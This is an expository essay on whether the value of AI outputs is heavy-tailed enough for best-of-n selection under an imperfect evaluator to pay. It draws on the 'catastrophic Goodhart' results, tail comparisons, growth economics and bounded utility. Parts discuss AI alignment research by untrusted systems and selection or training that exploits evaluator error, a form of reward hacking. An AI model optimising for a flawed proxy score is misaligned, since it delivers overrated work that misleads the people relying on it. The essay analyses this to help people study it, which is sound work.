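# Is the value of AI outputs heavy-tailed enough for extreme selection to pay?

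## Selecting the best of many outputs with an imperfect score

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to get better work out of an AI system. The system produces n candidate outputs, such as programs, proofs, research ideas or plans. An evaluator scores each one, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The evaluator can be a person, an experiment, another AI model acting as judge, a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate an output) or a verifier, which checks outputs against a fixed standard, as a proof checker or test suite does. One more candidate usually costs little, so n can run into the thousands or millions. However, few evaluators measure exactly what the user wants. The top scorer out of a million is probably good, but the evaluator probably also overrated it. Mathematically, which of these explanations dominates as n grows depends on the conditions.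 Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests that overrating will dominate.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) worked out the conditions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* They had in mind a case from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to have AI systems write alignment research, including systems that nobody yet has reason to trust. In the simplest model of that plan, someone samples documents at random from all strings of 10,000 bits and keeps those that people rate highly as alignment proposals. The plan is useful if judging a proposal is much easier than writing one, a point on which the alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. Thomas and Kwa recast the disagreement as a question about the distributions of proposal quality and rating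 error, asking how often a proposal is extraordinarily good and how often raters overrate one by an extraordinary amount. They advised making extreme misjudgements by raters very rare. Using V for a proposal's true quality, they wrote, "We don't know whether V is heavy- or light-tailed in real life."

### True value, proxy score and error

Let V be the true value of an output on some stated scale. For an alignment proposal Thomas and Kwa suggest the utility that it contributes to the future; for a program it might be the computing time saved. Let U be the proxy score, the number that the evaluator actually produces, and let X = U − V be the error. Then

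U = V + X.

Any score fits this equation, because X is defined to make it true. The real assumption is that V and X are independent, so knowing an output's value doesn't help predict the evaluator's error. Independence often fails in practice (ambitious plans tend to vary more in value and be harder to judge), but it is a simple starting point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model for "proposals" of any kind, including research papers, strategic plans and the weights of a neural network.

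Selection by threshold keeps every output whose score U is at least t. We want to know E[V | U ≥ t], the expected true value of the outputs that pass. Best-of-n selection corresponds roughly to a threshold that one output in n passes, so a larger n means a higher t. Thomas and Kwa warn that threshold selection poorly describes training a model by gradient descent, which has its own biases. This warning matters little for best-of-n, because the user does throw away the low scorers.

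The familiar version of the model makes both V and X normal. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government programme that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. The quality of the interventions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds unbiased noise, also with standard deviation 1. An intervention that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because a high score is evidence of quality and of luck in equal parts. If the noise has standard deviation 3, the expected quality is a tenth of the score, and a stellar result of 10 points to an intervention only one standard deviation above average. When both means are zero the general rule is

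E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Noise in the score reduces the gain from selection, but choosing a higher-scoring candidate always raises expected value, because each additional unit of score adds the same fraction of a unit of value. The top-scoring of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in value when the score is perfect, 2.3 when the noise is as large as the spread of value, and 1.0 when the noise is three times as large.

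Much of this comfort comes from the normal distribution, whose tail is unusually thin.

### Heavy, light and bounded tails

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with a class of 50 students. Height has a light tail, so if the students' heights add up to an unusually large total of about 300 feet, many of them are probably around six feet tall or a little more. Instagram follower counts have a heavy tail, so if the students' followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is presumably a celebrity with about a million, and the others add little to the total. Wealth also has a heavy tail. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, opens with a remark by the writer Clay Shirky that the top 1% of the population controls 35% of the wealth.

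Formally, a variable X is heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0, which means that its upper tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. A light tail falls off at least as fast as some exponential. One way to feel the difference is to ask how likely a variable that has already passed some level is to go one unit further:

- A normal variable that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it, and the chance keeps shrinking further out.
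- An exponential variable with mean 1 has a 37% chance of going another unit, at every level.
- A Pareto variable with tail index 2 has a 64% chance of going from 4 to 5, and a 98% chance of going from 100 to 101.

The Pareto distribution is the standard heavy-tailed example. With minimum m, it has P(V > v) = (m/v)^α for v ≥ m, where α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, is also heavy-tailed, but its tail is lighter than any Pareto's. Bounded value is at the other extreme, since it cannot exceed some ceiling. Examples include an exam mark out of 100 and the share of a fixed set of tests that a program passes.

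### Which tail wins

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about what happens as the threshold t rises without limit. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

When the error has a much heavier tail than the value, extreme selection achieves nothing:

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V].

This is catastrophic Goodhart: the outputs that pass are on average no better than outputs that nobody selected at all. "Much heavier" has an exact meaning here. For some p > 1,

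t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0,

so errors above t outnumber values above t by a factor that grows faster than t itself. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, which lognormal and Pareto errors both have.

When the error has a tail lighter than every exponential, as normal and bounded errors do, and V has no upper limit, the gains never end:

E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞.

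The formal condition on the error X is that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞. V only has to be unbounded above, and its tail can be far thinner than the error's.

The algebra is the same whichever summand people want, so Thomas and Kwa swap V and X in the catastrophic case. If value is subexponential and its tail is much heavier than that of the error, then E[X | U ≥ t] → E[X]. The selected outputs' errors are then no larger than average, and nearly all of a very high score is true value.

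How strongly a high threshold favours better outputs depends on the shape of the error. Suppose one output is worth a unit more than another, and the threshold is far above both. The better output needs one unit less of positive error to pass. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, errors above 4 are more than 100 times as common as errors above 5, and the ratio keeps growing further out. A high enough threshold therefore favours the better output by any given factor, however rare such outputs are. If the error is Pareto with index 2, errors above 99 are only 2% more common than errors above 100, so the better output gets almost no advantage, and that advantage shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

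Exponential error is the borderline case. With a mean error of 1, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7, however high the threshold is. If value is normal with standard deviation 1, the expected value of the selected outputs rises to exactly one standard deviation above average and stays there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same kind of plateau appears when value is uniform between 0 and 1. So an error tail that is light only in the broad sense isn't quite enough for unlimited gains.

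Under heavy-tailed error, selection can work only if an output is so valuable that its value alone passes the threshold. When both tails are heavy, a very high score nearly always comes from one big jump, in the value or in the error, rather than a moderate amount of each. Thomas and Kwa illustrate this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|) for both. The winning score is then almost all value or almost all error, with equal probability. Halving the value of every output while leaving the errors unchanged makes a jump of at least 100 about 46 times as likely in the error as in the value, and a jump of at least 1,000 about 350,000 times as likely. As the threshold rises, the probability that the winning score comes from value approaches zero.

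Catastrophic Goodhart requires the probability that a high score came from value to fall faster than the threshold t grows, hence the condition p > 1. When the score does come from value, the output is worth about t, so even a small chance of this can keep the average up. If value and error have Pareto tails with indices α_V and α_X, the condition becomes α_V > α_X + 1. With α_V = 2.5 and α_X = 2, the error has the heavier tail and most outputs selected at a high threshold are poor, yet the expected true value of a selected output still grows in proportion to √t. A user who can tolerate many poor outputs to get one excellent one should keep selecting, but a user who will act on a single output and has no other way to check it may not want to.

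These results describe the limit of extreme selection, and it can take a great deal of selection to get near that limit. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, value has tail index 6 and error has tail index 2.5, so error must eventually dominate the highest scores, but the spread of the error is only 1/256 of the spread of value. Score and value became negatively correlated among the selected candidates only when about one candidate in four million was selected. Someone using that evaluator to pick the best of a few thousand would not have noticed a problem.

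The collapse can also come sooner. In a variation, Neyman gives each trial an unknown amount of noise, drawn from a lognormal distribution. The noise is usually between 1 and 3 standard deviations, but a few trials are much noisier, which gives the errors a heavy tail. The expected quality of an intervention then peaks at 0.57, roughly the 72nd percentile, when the score is about 2.8. Above that score, a better result lowers the expected quality because it mostly suggests that the trial was noisy.

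If value and error are independent, selection never does worse on average than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix by Thomas and Kwa (2023), has a short proof. When the error is fixed at some x, an output passes the threshold t if its value V is at least t − x, and discarding the lower values can only raise the average or leave it unchanged. This is true for every x, so it is true overall. "Catastrophic" is therefore a strong word for a failure in which all the effort of generating and scoring is wasted. Doing worse than random on average requires value and error to depend on each other.

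### What heavy-tailed value buys

Value therefore doesn't need to be heavy-tailed for hard selection to be worthwhile. With normal value and normal error, the expected value of the winner keeps rising as selection gets harder, though slowly. Nor does heavy-tailed value guarantee that hard selection works. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which the tail of value falls off like exp(−v^0.8), which is heavy by the formal definition, while the density of the error falls off like exp(−2√x), which is heavier. As the threshold goes up, the expected value of the selected outputs rises at first, then falls back to where it began. So even if great research ideas are worth thousands of ordinary ones, whether a user should generate a million ideas and take the top scorer also depends on the evaluator's error.

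When value is heavy-tailed, the gain from selection grows faster as the number of candidates increases. If the score is perfect, so that U = V, the user gets the best candidate. Its expected value is shown below, alongside the average value of a single unselected output.

| Distribution of true value | One output | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 (bounded) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
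| Standard normal (light) | 0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 (light) | 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 (heavy) | 2 | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

The expected maximum of n draws is exactly n/(n + 1) for the uniform and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for the exponential. The normal maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln n), and the Pareto maximum grows like n^(1/α), which is √n here. Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore adds about 1.6 to the normal maximum and 6.9 to the exponential, but multiplies the Pareto maximum by more than 30. The lognormal maximum grows more slowly than any power of n but faster than any power of ln n.

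The Pareto averages somewhat overstate what a typical user gets. In half of all batches of 1,000, the best candidate is worth less than 38. The mean is 56 because the occasional batch with an extremely valuable candidate raises it considerably.

Small differences in the rate greatly change how many candidates are worth generating. Suppose each one costs 0.001 on the table's scale. A user with a perfect score should stop at about 30 candidates if value is uniform, around 300 if it is normal, 1,000 if it is exponential, and nearly 800,000 if it is Pareto with α = 2. The four scales are not strictly comparable, but no reasonable rescaling would close a gap of that size.

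Heavy tails also make selection more tolerant of bad evaluators. Suppose an evaluator's errors are normal with standard deviation 3. If the candidates' values are standard normal, its top pick from a million is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 4.9 for a perfect evaluator, which would need only ten candidates to reach 1.5. If the values are instead Pareto with α = 2 and minimum 1, the evaluator is still nearly useless for telling ordinary outputs apart, because its typical error is larger than the median candidate's value of 1.4. But its largest overestimate in a million tries is only around 15, so picking the top scorer loses at most about 15, on average, out of an available 1,772.

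In the comments on *how much do you believe your results* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Neyman's heavy discounting of good results relies on the true spread of quality being about as large as the noise. If the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean, normally distributed error hardly affects the estimate of it. This is right if the noise is of ordinary size and the errors are normal. But Neyman's closing questions allow for the possibility that quality and noise both have fatter tails than in his model, and then we have to compare the tails again. If the evaluator's errors are also Pareto with α = 2 and minimum 1, a winner's very high score is as likely to come from a huge error as from very high quality.

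## The case that value is heavy-tailed and hard selection pays

Optimists about best-of-n selection think that value has the heavier tail. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The true value of an AI system's outputs has a heavy upper tail, so a few outputs are worth hundreds of ordinary ones.
2. The evaluator's errors, on the same scale, have a lighter upper tail.
3. The errors are independent of value.
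4. Extra candidates are cheap, and each one is a fresh draw from the same distribution.

If all four premises are true, the top scorer in a large batch is probably a real success, and its expected value grows with batch size nearly as fast as it would under a perfect evaluator. This conclusion follows mathematically from the premises, but the premises are empirical, and whether they hold may depend on the task and the evaluator.

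Suppose value is Pareto with tail index 1.5, error is Pareto with tail index 2.5, and both have a minimum of 1. The chance that value alone exceeds 100 is 100^(−1.5), or one in a thousand. The chance that error alone exceeds 100 is 100^(−2.5), or one in a hundred thousand. A score above 100 is about 100 times as likely to come from value as from error, so about 99% of such scores belong to outputs of exceptional value. If the two indices were swapped, the figure would be about 1%.

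These percentages are approximate because they ignore the few points that the smaller quantity adds to the score and the rare cases in which two moderately large amounts add up to 100. These omissions hardly matter at a score of 100, but they would at a score of 5.

In the favourable case, an output that scores above 100 is worth about 290 on average, compared with 3 for an unselected output. In the unfavourable case, it is worth about 3.3, compared with 1.7. The user can't tell from scores alone which case applies, because V + X has exactly the same distribution in both. The user needs independent evidence about value or the evaluator's mistakes.

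The sizes of value and error matter as well as their tail indices. Suppose value still has index 1.5 and error 2.5, but the errors are ten times larger, with a minimum of 10. Value explains only about a quarter of the scores above 100, half of those above 300 or so, and 99% of those above about 30,000, a score that one output in five million reaches. Someone who picks the best of 1,000 with that evaluator will pick a large error more than half the time, even though value has the heavier tail.

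### Why a few outputs might be worth far more than the rest

One reason to expect a heavy tail is that value often depends on several factors that multiply. A research idea is useful only if the question matters, the method works, the execution is sound and other people take it up. Failing on one factor can make the idea nearly worthless, while doing well on all of them makes it worth far more than average. If an idea starts with a value of 1 and ten independent factors each double or halve that value with equal probability, the median idea is worth 1, the mean is about 9, and the best possible idea is worth 1,024. The best 1% of ideas account for 38% of the total value. If we added the factors instead, the best possible idea would be worth only 1.6 times the average.

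The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so a product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal. This approximation works well for ordinary ideas but can fail far out in the tail, which is what matters for extreme selection. In the ten-factor example, value cannot exceed 1,024, and a batch of 5,000 ideas almost always contains one that reaches this maximum, so further candidates add nothing. Multiplication is a good reason to expect very unequal value among a few hundred ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about the one-in-a-million idea.

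Value may also be heavy-tailed because some benefits scale with the number of users. Software, drug designs and theorems cost little to copy, so their total value is roughly the benefit per user times the number of users. A compiler change that saves a second a day is worth little to one person, but with a hundred million users it saves more than three years of time every day. If the number of users follows a Pareto distribution and the benefit per user is light-tailed and independent of it, total value is heavy-tailed with the same index as the number of users. World population limits the number of users, but with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of one user, only about one output in 700 trillion would reach eight billion people.

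However, the number of users also depends on timing, marketing and luck, which an evaluator mostly can't see in advance. Suppose benefit per user is exponential with mean 1 and the number of users is Pareto with index 1.5. From a batch of 1,000 outputs, an evaluator who could foresee total value would pick one worth about 320 on average. An evaluator who judges benefit per user perfectly but can't predict how many people will use each output would pick one worth about 22. Neyman calls this a partial measurement, meaning one that captures only some of an intervention's effects. Selection at the draft stage can therefore achieve less than a heavy tail among finished products or published papers would suggest.

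The third mechanism is recombination. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, metallurgical advances and a wine press. It also cites evidence that about half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. If a recipe can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes. With 300 ingredients, there are more recipes than atoms in the universe. Most are useless, such as chicken ice cream, an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

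Recombination increases the number of candidates but doesn't by itself make the tail of value heavier. The tail does become heavier if combining two good ideas multiplies their benefits, but this is the multiplicative mechanism again. Economists have argued about whether a large supply of candidates can substitute for a heavy tail, using models similar to best-of-n selection.

### Kortum's Pareto draws and Jones's reply

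In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) modelled researchers as sampling production techniques from probability distributions. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so an industry's productivity is the best of n draws, where n is the number of techniques researchers have tried.

One model of research was designed to explain why the number of patents stayed roughly constant while research effort grew exponentially. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In the model, a patent is a technique that beats the current best. After n draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/n, whatever distribution the draws come from. If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year, each year brings 0.04n new draws, so the expected number of records per industry stays at about 0.04 a year.

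Productivity also kept growing over this period, and Kortum infers from this that the distribution must have a certain form, which the Pareto has. The best of n Pareto draws grows like n^(1/α), so if n grows by 4% a year and α is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. If the draws come from an exponential distribution instead, the best one grows only like ln n. The same 4% growth in n then adds a constant amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

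If this is right, two centuries of steady economic growth are evidence that the value of ideas has a Pareto tail. But Jones points out that exponential growth might be the cause of Pareto distributions rather than the result, because economists have also shown how it can generate them, for example in the sizes of cities. He also shows that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail.

In Jones's model, ideas are recipes, and a society that has worked through N ingredients has evaluated all 2^N recipes they can form. He assumes that N grows exponentially as the number of researchers grows. The best of 2^N draws from an exponential distribution is proportional to ln(2^N), which is N times a constant, so if N grows by 2% a year, so does the productivity of the best recipe. The number of draws grows fast enough to compensate for the thin tail. Normal draws also produce steady growth, but at half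 the rate. With lognormal draws, growth accelerates without limit because, as Jones explains, the percentage increments are normal, which makes the tail too thick for steady growth.

The two models also differ on patents. In Kortum's, a new record is on average a proportional improvement on the old one, so a constant number of records is enough for steady growth. In Jones's, records are small improvements, and steady growth needs exponentially more of them. The US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have increased the rate of economic growth eightfold, which didn't happen. A separate count of breakthrough patents, which researchers identified from the patents' text, rose more than twentyfold over a century. Academic publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970.

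Jones reads this as tentative support for thin tails. He grants that the meaning of a patent may have changed, and the breakthrough series is erratic: it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, then rose about eightfold by 2002. I wouldn't conclude from these data that the tail of ideas is thin, but they remove one of the better theoretical reasons for believing it is Pareto. Economists have also measured the sizes of individual innovations, which are more direct evidence.

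Someone using an AI system probably can't copy Jones's solution to thin tails, because it requires evaluating every combination, and even 60 ingredients have about 10^18 combinations. Jones answers a similar worry about human researchers by suggesting that only good ideas take long to evaluate, since people can dismiss a bad one like chicken ice cream at once. He compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who find strong moves without examining every line of play. An AI system that rarely proposes hopeless combinations might similarly save a lot of evaluation. But Jones's model also assumes that researchers learn each recipe's productivity exactly, so it doesn't support premise 2.

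### The price of doubling the best result

If value is exponentially distributed, a user who pays for each candidate must buy n² candidates instead of n to double the value of the best one, because ln(n²) = 2 ln n. If value follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the user needs only 2^α · n. In the table, "the best of n" means the level that one candidate in n exceeds, and the figures are for a perfect evaluator.

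| Distribution of true value | To double the best of 1,000 | To double the best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 billion | about 10^21 |
| Exponential | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Lognormal (log has standard deviation 1) | 13,000 | 39 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 2,800 | 2.8 million |

With a Pareto tail, each doubling of value multiplies the number of candidates needed by the same factor. With an exponential tail, the second doubling requires a million times as many candidates as the first. With a lognormal tail, the factor rises from 13 to 39, which over this range is much closer to the Pareto than to the exponential. A lognormal with a wide enough spread would therefore support the optimists' case nearly as well as a Pareto.

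Large gains from extreme selection require a fairly small tail index α. A Pareto distribution with α = 10 is heavy-tailed by definition, but doubling the best of 1,000 draws from it takes about a million draws, the same as for an exponential distribution. Evidence that value is heavy-tailed therefore isn't enough to justify generating millions of candidates unless it comes with an estimate of α.

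Suppose that falling prices let a laboratory double its number of candidates every year. Each year, the new half of the batch has a 50% chance of containing the best candidate, whatever the distribution of value. But the distribution affects how much the best result tends to improve. If value is exponential with mean 1, the best result improves by about 0.7 a year, which soon becomes a small percentage. If value is Pareto with α = 2, the best result improves by 41% a year.

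### Errors with a lighter tail

Statisticians compared tails in this way long before anyone applied the comparison to AI. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions*, credit Dawid (1973) and several later papers by O'Hagan with conditions for resolving a conflict between data and a prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the data. These conditions determine whether the analysis rejects the surprising data or the prior. In best-of-n, the surprising data are a very high score. The user should mostly believe that score if value has a heavier tail than error, and mostly ignore it if error has the heavier tail.

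Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, prove a version of the first case. When the errors are normal and the prior has a power-law tail, the best estimate of a large value approaches the observation. If the errors have standard deviation σ and value has tail index α, an output with a large score u is worth on average about σ²(α + 1)/u less than its score. With σ = 3 and α = 2, a score of 100 should be lowered by only about 0.3. In Neyman's model, where quality is normal, the same amount of noise requires cutting every score to a tenth.

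Assuming that value is normally distributed can be a serious mistake. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulates experiments that look better than they are because they were selected for their results. It draws the true effects from t-distributions with heavier or lighter tails. In the heaviest-tailed cases, discounting every result under a normal prior was worse than taking the results at face value. The paper's hybrid method, which also discounts results, beat face value for every tail tested, so heavy tails are not a reason to stop discounting altogether. When every candidate's score is equally noisy, this kind of discount doesn't change which output is selected, but it does affect whether the user should act on that output and how much another thousand candidates are worth.

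Light-tailed error also helps when a developer trains a model on a reward instead of picking among its outputs. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward's errors are light-tailed, relaxing this penalty lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true value.

The comments under Neyman's 2023 post include an exchange about whether errors are light-tailed. The reader who objected that normal error hardly matters when the best intervention is far better than the rest also thought that experimental noise should be normal. A trial averages over many participants, so by the central limit theorem its error is approximately normal, with variance inversely proportional to the number of participants.

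Neyman replied that the noise in each of his trials was also normal, and that the heavy tail of the errors came from uncertainty about the size of that noise, which he modeled as lognormal. He added that a power law might also have been reasonable, and that the standard error could plausibly be proportional to the effect size, in which case a heavy tail in one implies a heavy tail in the other. The reader saw no reason to think they were proportional. The noisiest trials are probably not orders of magnitude noisier than average, even though the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than average. Neyman accepted that people can estimate the standard error of a clean experiment well, but thought the real world is rarely that clean.

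I think the reader is right about well-run trials and about AI evaluations that resemble them, such as timing a program over a thousand runs. But the central limit theorem covers only errors that are independent across repetitions. If a test suite misses a whole class of bugs, or an AI judge overrates confident prose, repeating the evaluation repeats the error. Even when errors are independent, averaging helps less than people might expect if the errors are heavy-tailed. With a tail index of 2.5, averaging ten scores makes extreme errors about 32 times rarer but leaves the index at 2.5.

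The reader conceded that the argument from the central limit theorem fails if effects are measured on a logarithmic scale, but didn't see why anyone would do that. This matters for AI judges, because a judge who says that one research idea is worth ten times as much as another is using such a scale. An ordinary error on that scale multiplies the true value by some factor, so errors grow with value and premise 3 fails too.

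### Independence and fresh draws

Premise 3 can also fail because the score has a maximum. Suppose a rater scores proposals from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 both to a proposal worth 10 and to one worth 10,000. The error on the second is −9,990, and further sampling won't help the rater tell the two apart. Even if value is heavy-tailed, selection can exploit the tail only up to the value at which scores reach their maximum.

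Some candidates' scores can be noisier than others', even when the noise is unrelated to the candidates' value. Kenney (2019), in *Consistency of Ranking Estimators*, studies how to rank many units, such as genes or business projects, from estimates of varying accuracy. Ranking by the raw estimate tends to put many false positives at the top, because the noisiest estimates are the most extreme. Optimists can reply that the user should rank by expected value given the score and its accuracy, but this requires assuming a distribution of value. Kenney proves that the ranking can still be correct in the limit when the assumed distribution is wrong, provided that distribution isn't too light-tailed and the measurement errors shrink fast enough as the number of candidates grows.

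Someone who goes from a thousand candidates to a million with the same evaluator doesn't meet the second condition. The optimistic argument can still hold, because finding one excellent candidate is much easier than ordering a million correctly. But Kenney's result suggests spending part of a larger budget on better evaluation, for example by scoring the top hundred candidates again with a slower, more accurate test.

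Premise 4 is easy to overlook because text is so easy to generate. Jones assumes that draws are independent, and notes that recipes with many ingredients in common may have similar productivity. His results probably still hold if the correlation falls off quickly. An AI system that answers the same prompt a thousand times may produce a hundred variations on each of ten ideas. If the variations on an idea are all worth about the same, the user effectively has ten draws. With a perfect evaluator and Pareto value with α = 2, the best output would then be worth about 6 on average, instead of the 56 expected from a thousand independent draws.

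## The case that value is bounded or levels off

Even with cheap, independent candidates and an accurate evaluator, a user may gain almost nothing from the ten-thousandth candidate if the best of the first hundred was already close to the best possible. Premise 1 of the optimists' argument then fails, at least in the part of the tail that matters. True value might have a ceiling because the task has one, because users care less and less about further improvements, because physical resources are finite, or because utility itself has an upper limit. These reasons put the ceiling at very different heights, and its height determines whether it affects someone who generates a thousand or a million candidates.

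### Ceilings in tasks, demand and resources

If the user only wants a correct proof, a proof's true value is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose 1% of an AI system's proofs are correct and the proof checker makes no mistakes. The chance that a batch of n candidates contains a correct proof is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. After the first correct proof, further candidates add nothing. But if only one proof in a million is correct, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to n for the first few hundred thousand candidates. So selecting from a very large batch can be worthwhile even when value is only 0 or 1, provided that success is rare.

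Other tasks have a ceiling because the AI system works on only part of the whole. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in one function, which the AI system tries to speed up. Making the function twice as fast cuts the total to 90 seconds, ten times as fast to 82, and a thousand times as fast to 80.02. Speeding up this function can never make the program more than 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. Even if the function's speed-up followed a Pareto distribution, the benefit to someone waiting for the program would be bounded.

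These ceilings depend on how the user frames the task. A proof of a famous conjecture is worth more than a proof of a minor lemma, though both are correct, so a user who lets the system choose what to prove doesn't face a ceiling of 1. A candidate that also rewrites the other 80% of the program can exceed the factor of 1.25.

Even when a task leaves room for better outputs, people may gain little from the improvement. Cutting a web page's loading time from ten seconds to one matters to its readers, but few would notice a cut from a hundredth of a second to a thousandth. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér made a similar point about money in 1728, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts. He thought twenty million coins were worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, because ten million would already satisfy every reasonable desire.

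Physical limits apply to everything, but they are often remote. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that the value of the buildings limits catastrophe insurance losses, which otherwise have a heavy tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the upper limit on deaths in a pandemic. Any finite limit makes the mean finite, even if the data look as though they came from a distribution with an infinite mean. The fuel that a better power station design could save is likewise limited to the very large amount that power stations burn.

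### Measuring value in logarithms

Value can also level off without ever reaching a ceiling. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. If a user values outputs in this way, a heavy tail becomes a light one. Suppose V is Pareto with minimum m and tail index α. Then ln(V/m) exceeds y exactly when V exceeds m · e^y, so

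P(ln(V/m) > y) = e^(−αy),

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal by definition, so its tail is thinner still.

With α = 1, the best value is typically about 1,400 times the minimum in 1,000 draws and about 1.4 million times the minimum in 1,000,000 draws. The extra draws multiply the best value by 1,000 but add only ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to its natural logarithm. Increasing the logarithm by another 6.9 takes a billion draws in total.

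Weaker forms of diminishing value keep the tail heavy. Cramér also considered the square root of wealth as a measure of its worth. The square root of a Pareto variable with tail index α is also Pareto, with index 2α. In the example with α = 1, going from a thousand draws to a million would still multiply the best result by about 32 on the square-root scale.

Whether value is heavy-tailed depends on the scale used to measure it. The choice of scale affects how much value another thousand candidates would add and how much risk the user should take to get an exceptional one. It doesn't affect which candidate a perfect evaluator would pick, as long as the scale preserves the ranking.

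The scale used to measure value has to reflect what the user wants. Suppose one research idea will save 1,000 lives, and another will save either 10 or 100,000 with equal probability. On a base-10 logarithmic scale both have an average value of 3, but the second saves 50,005 lives on average. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should prefer the second, and should ignore any finding that the logarithm of lives saved has a light tail. A logarithmic scale suits a user who cares equally about each doubling, and is otherwise just convenient for drawing graphs.

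### The St Petersburg gamble and bounded utility

The most general argument for a ceiling comes from decision theory. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n if this takes n flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

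The chance of winning more than $2^n in this gamble is 1/2^n, so the prize has roughly the same heavy tail as a Pareto distribution with α = 1, whose mean is also infinite. If the value of an AI system's outputs had such a tail with no ceiling, a single unselected output would have infinite expected value.

A ceiling on the prizes makes the price of playing the St. Petersburg game reasonable. If no prize can be worth more than $2^24, about $17 million, the expected winnings are only $25, and doubling the ceiling adds $1. Valuing winnings by their square root, as Cramér did, or by their logarithm, as Bernoulli did, also gives a finite price. In Cramér's version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, playing is worth about as much as 2.9 coins for certain.

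However, diminishing value without a ceiling resolves the paradox only for the original game. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. If utility is the logarithm of money, a prize of e^(2^n) dollars has a utility of 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again. Large enough prizes have the same effect for any utility function that grows without limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded.

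The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answer that even a tiny chance that the offer is genuine makes its expected utility infinite. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that the prizes needn't be money and might instead be open-ended activities, such as "engaging in research with possibly spectacular results".

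*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that bounded and unbounded utility both have unpleasant consequences. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and lower the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10^21, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

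Any theory about such choices must have at least one of three properties:

- It is timid if it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is reckless if it gives up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It is non-transitive if it sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

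For someone who maximises expected utility, a bounded utility function implies timidity and an unbounded one implies recklessness.

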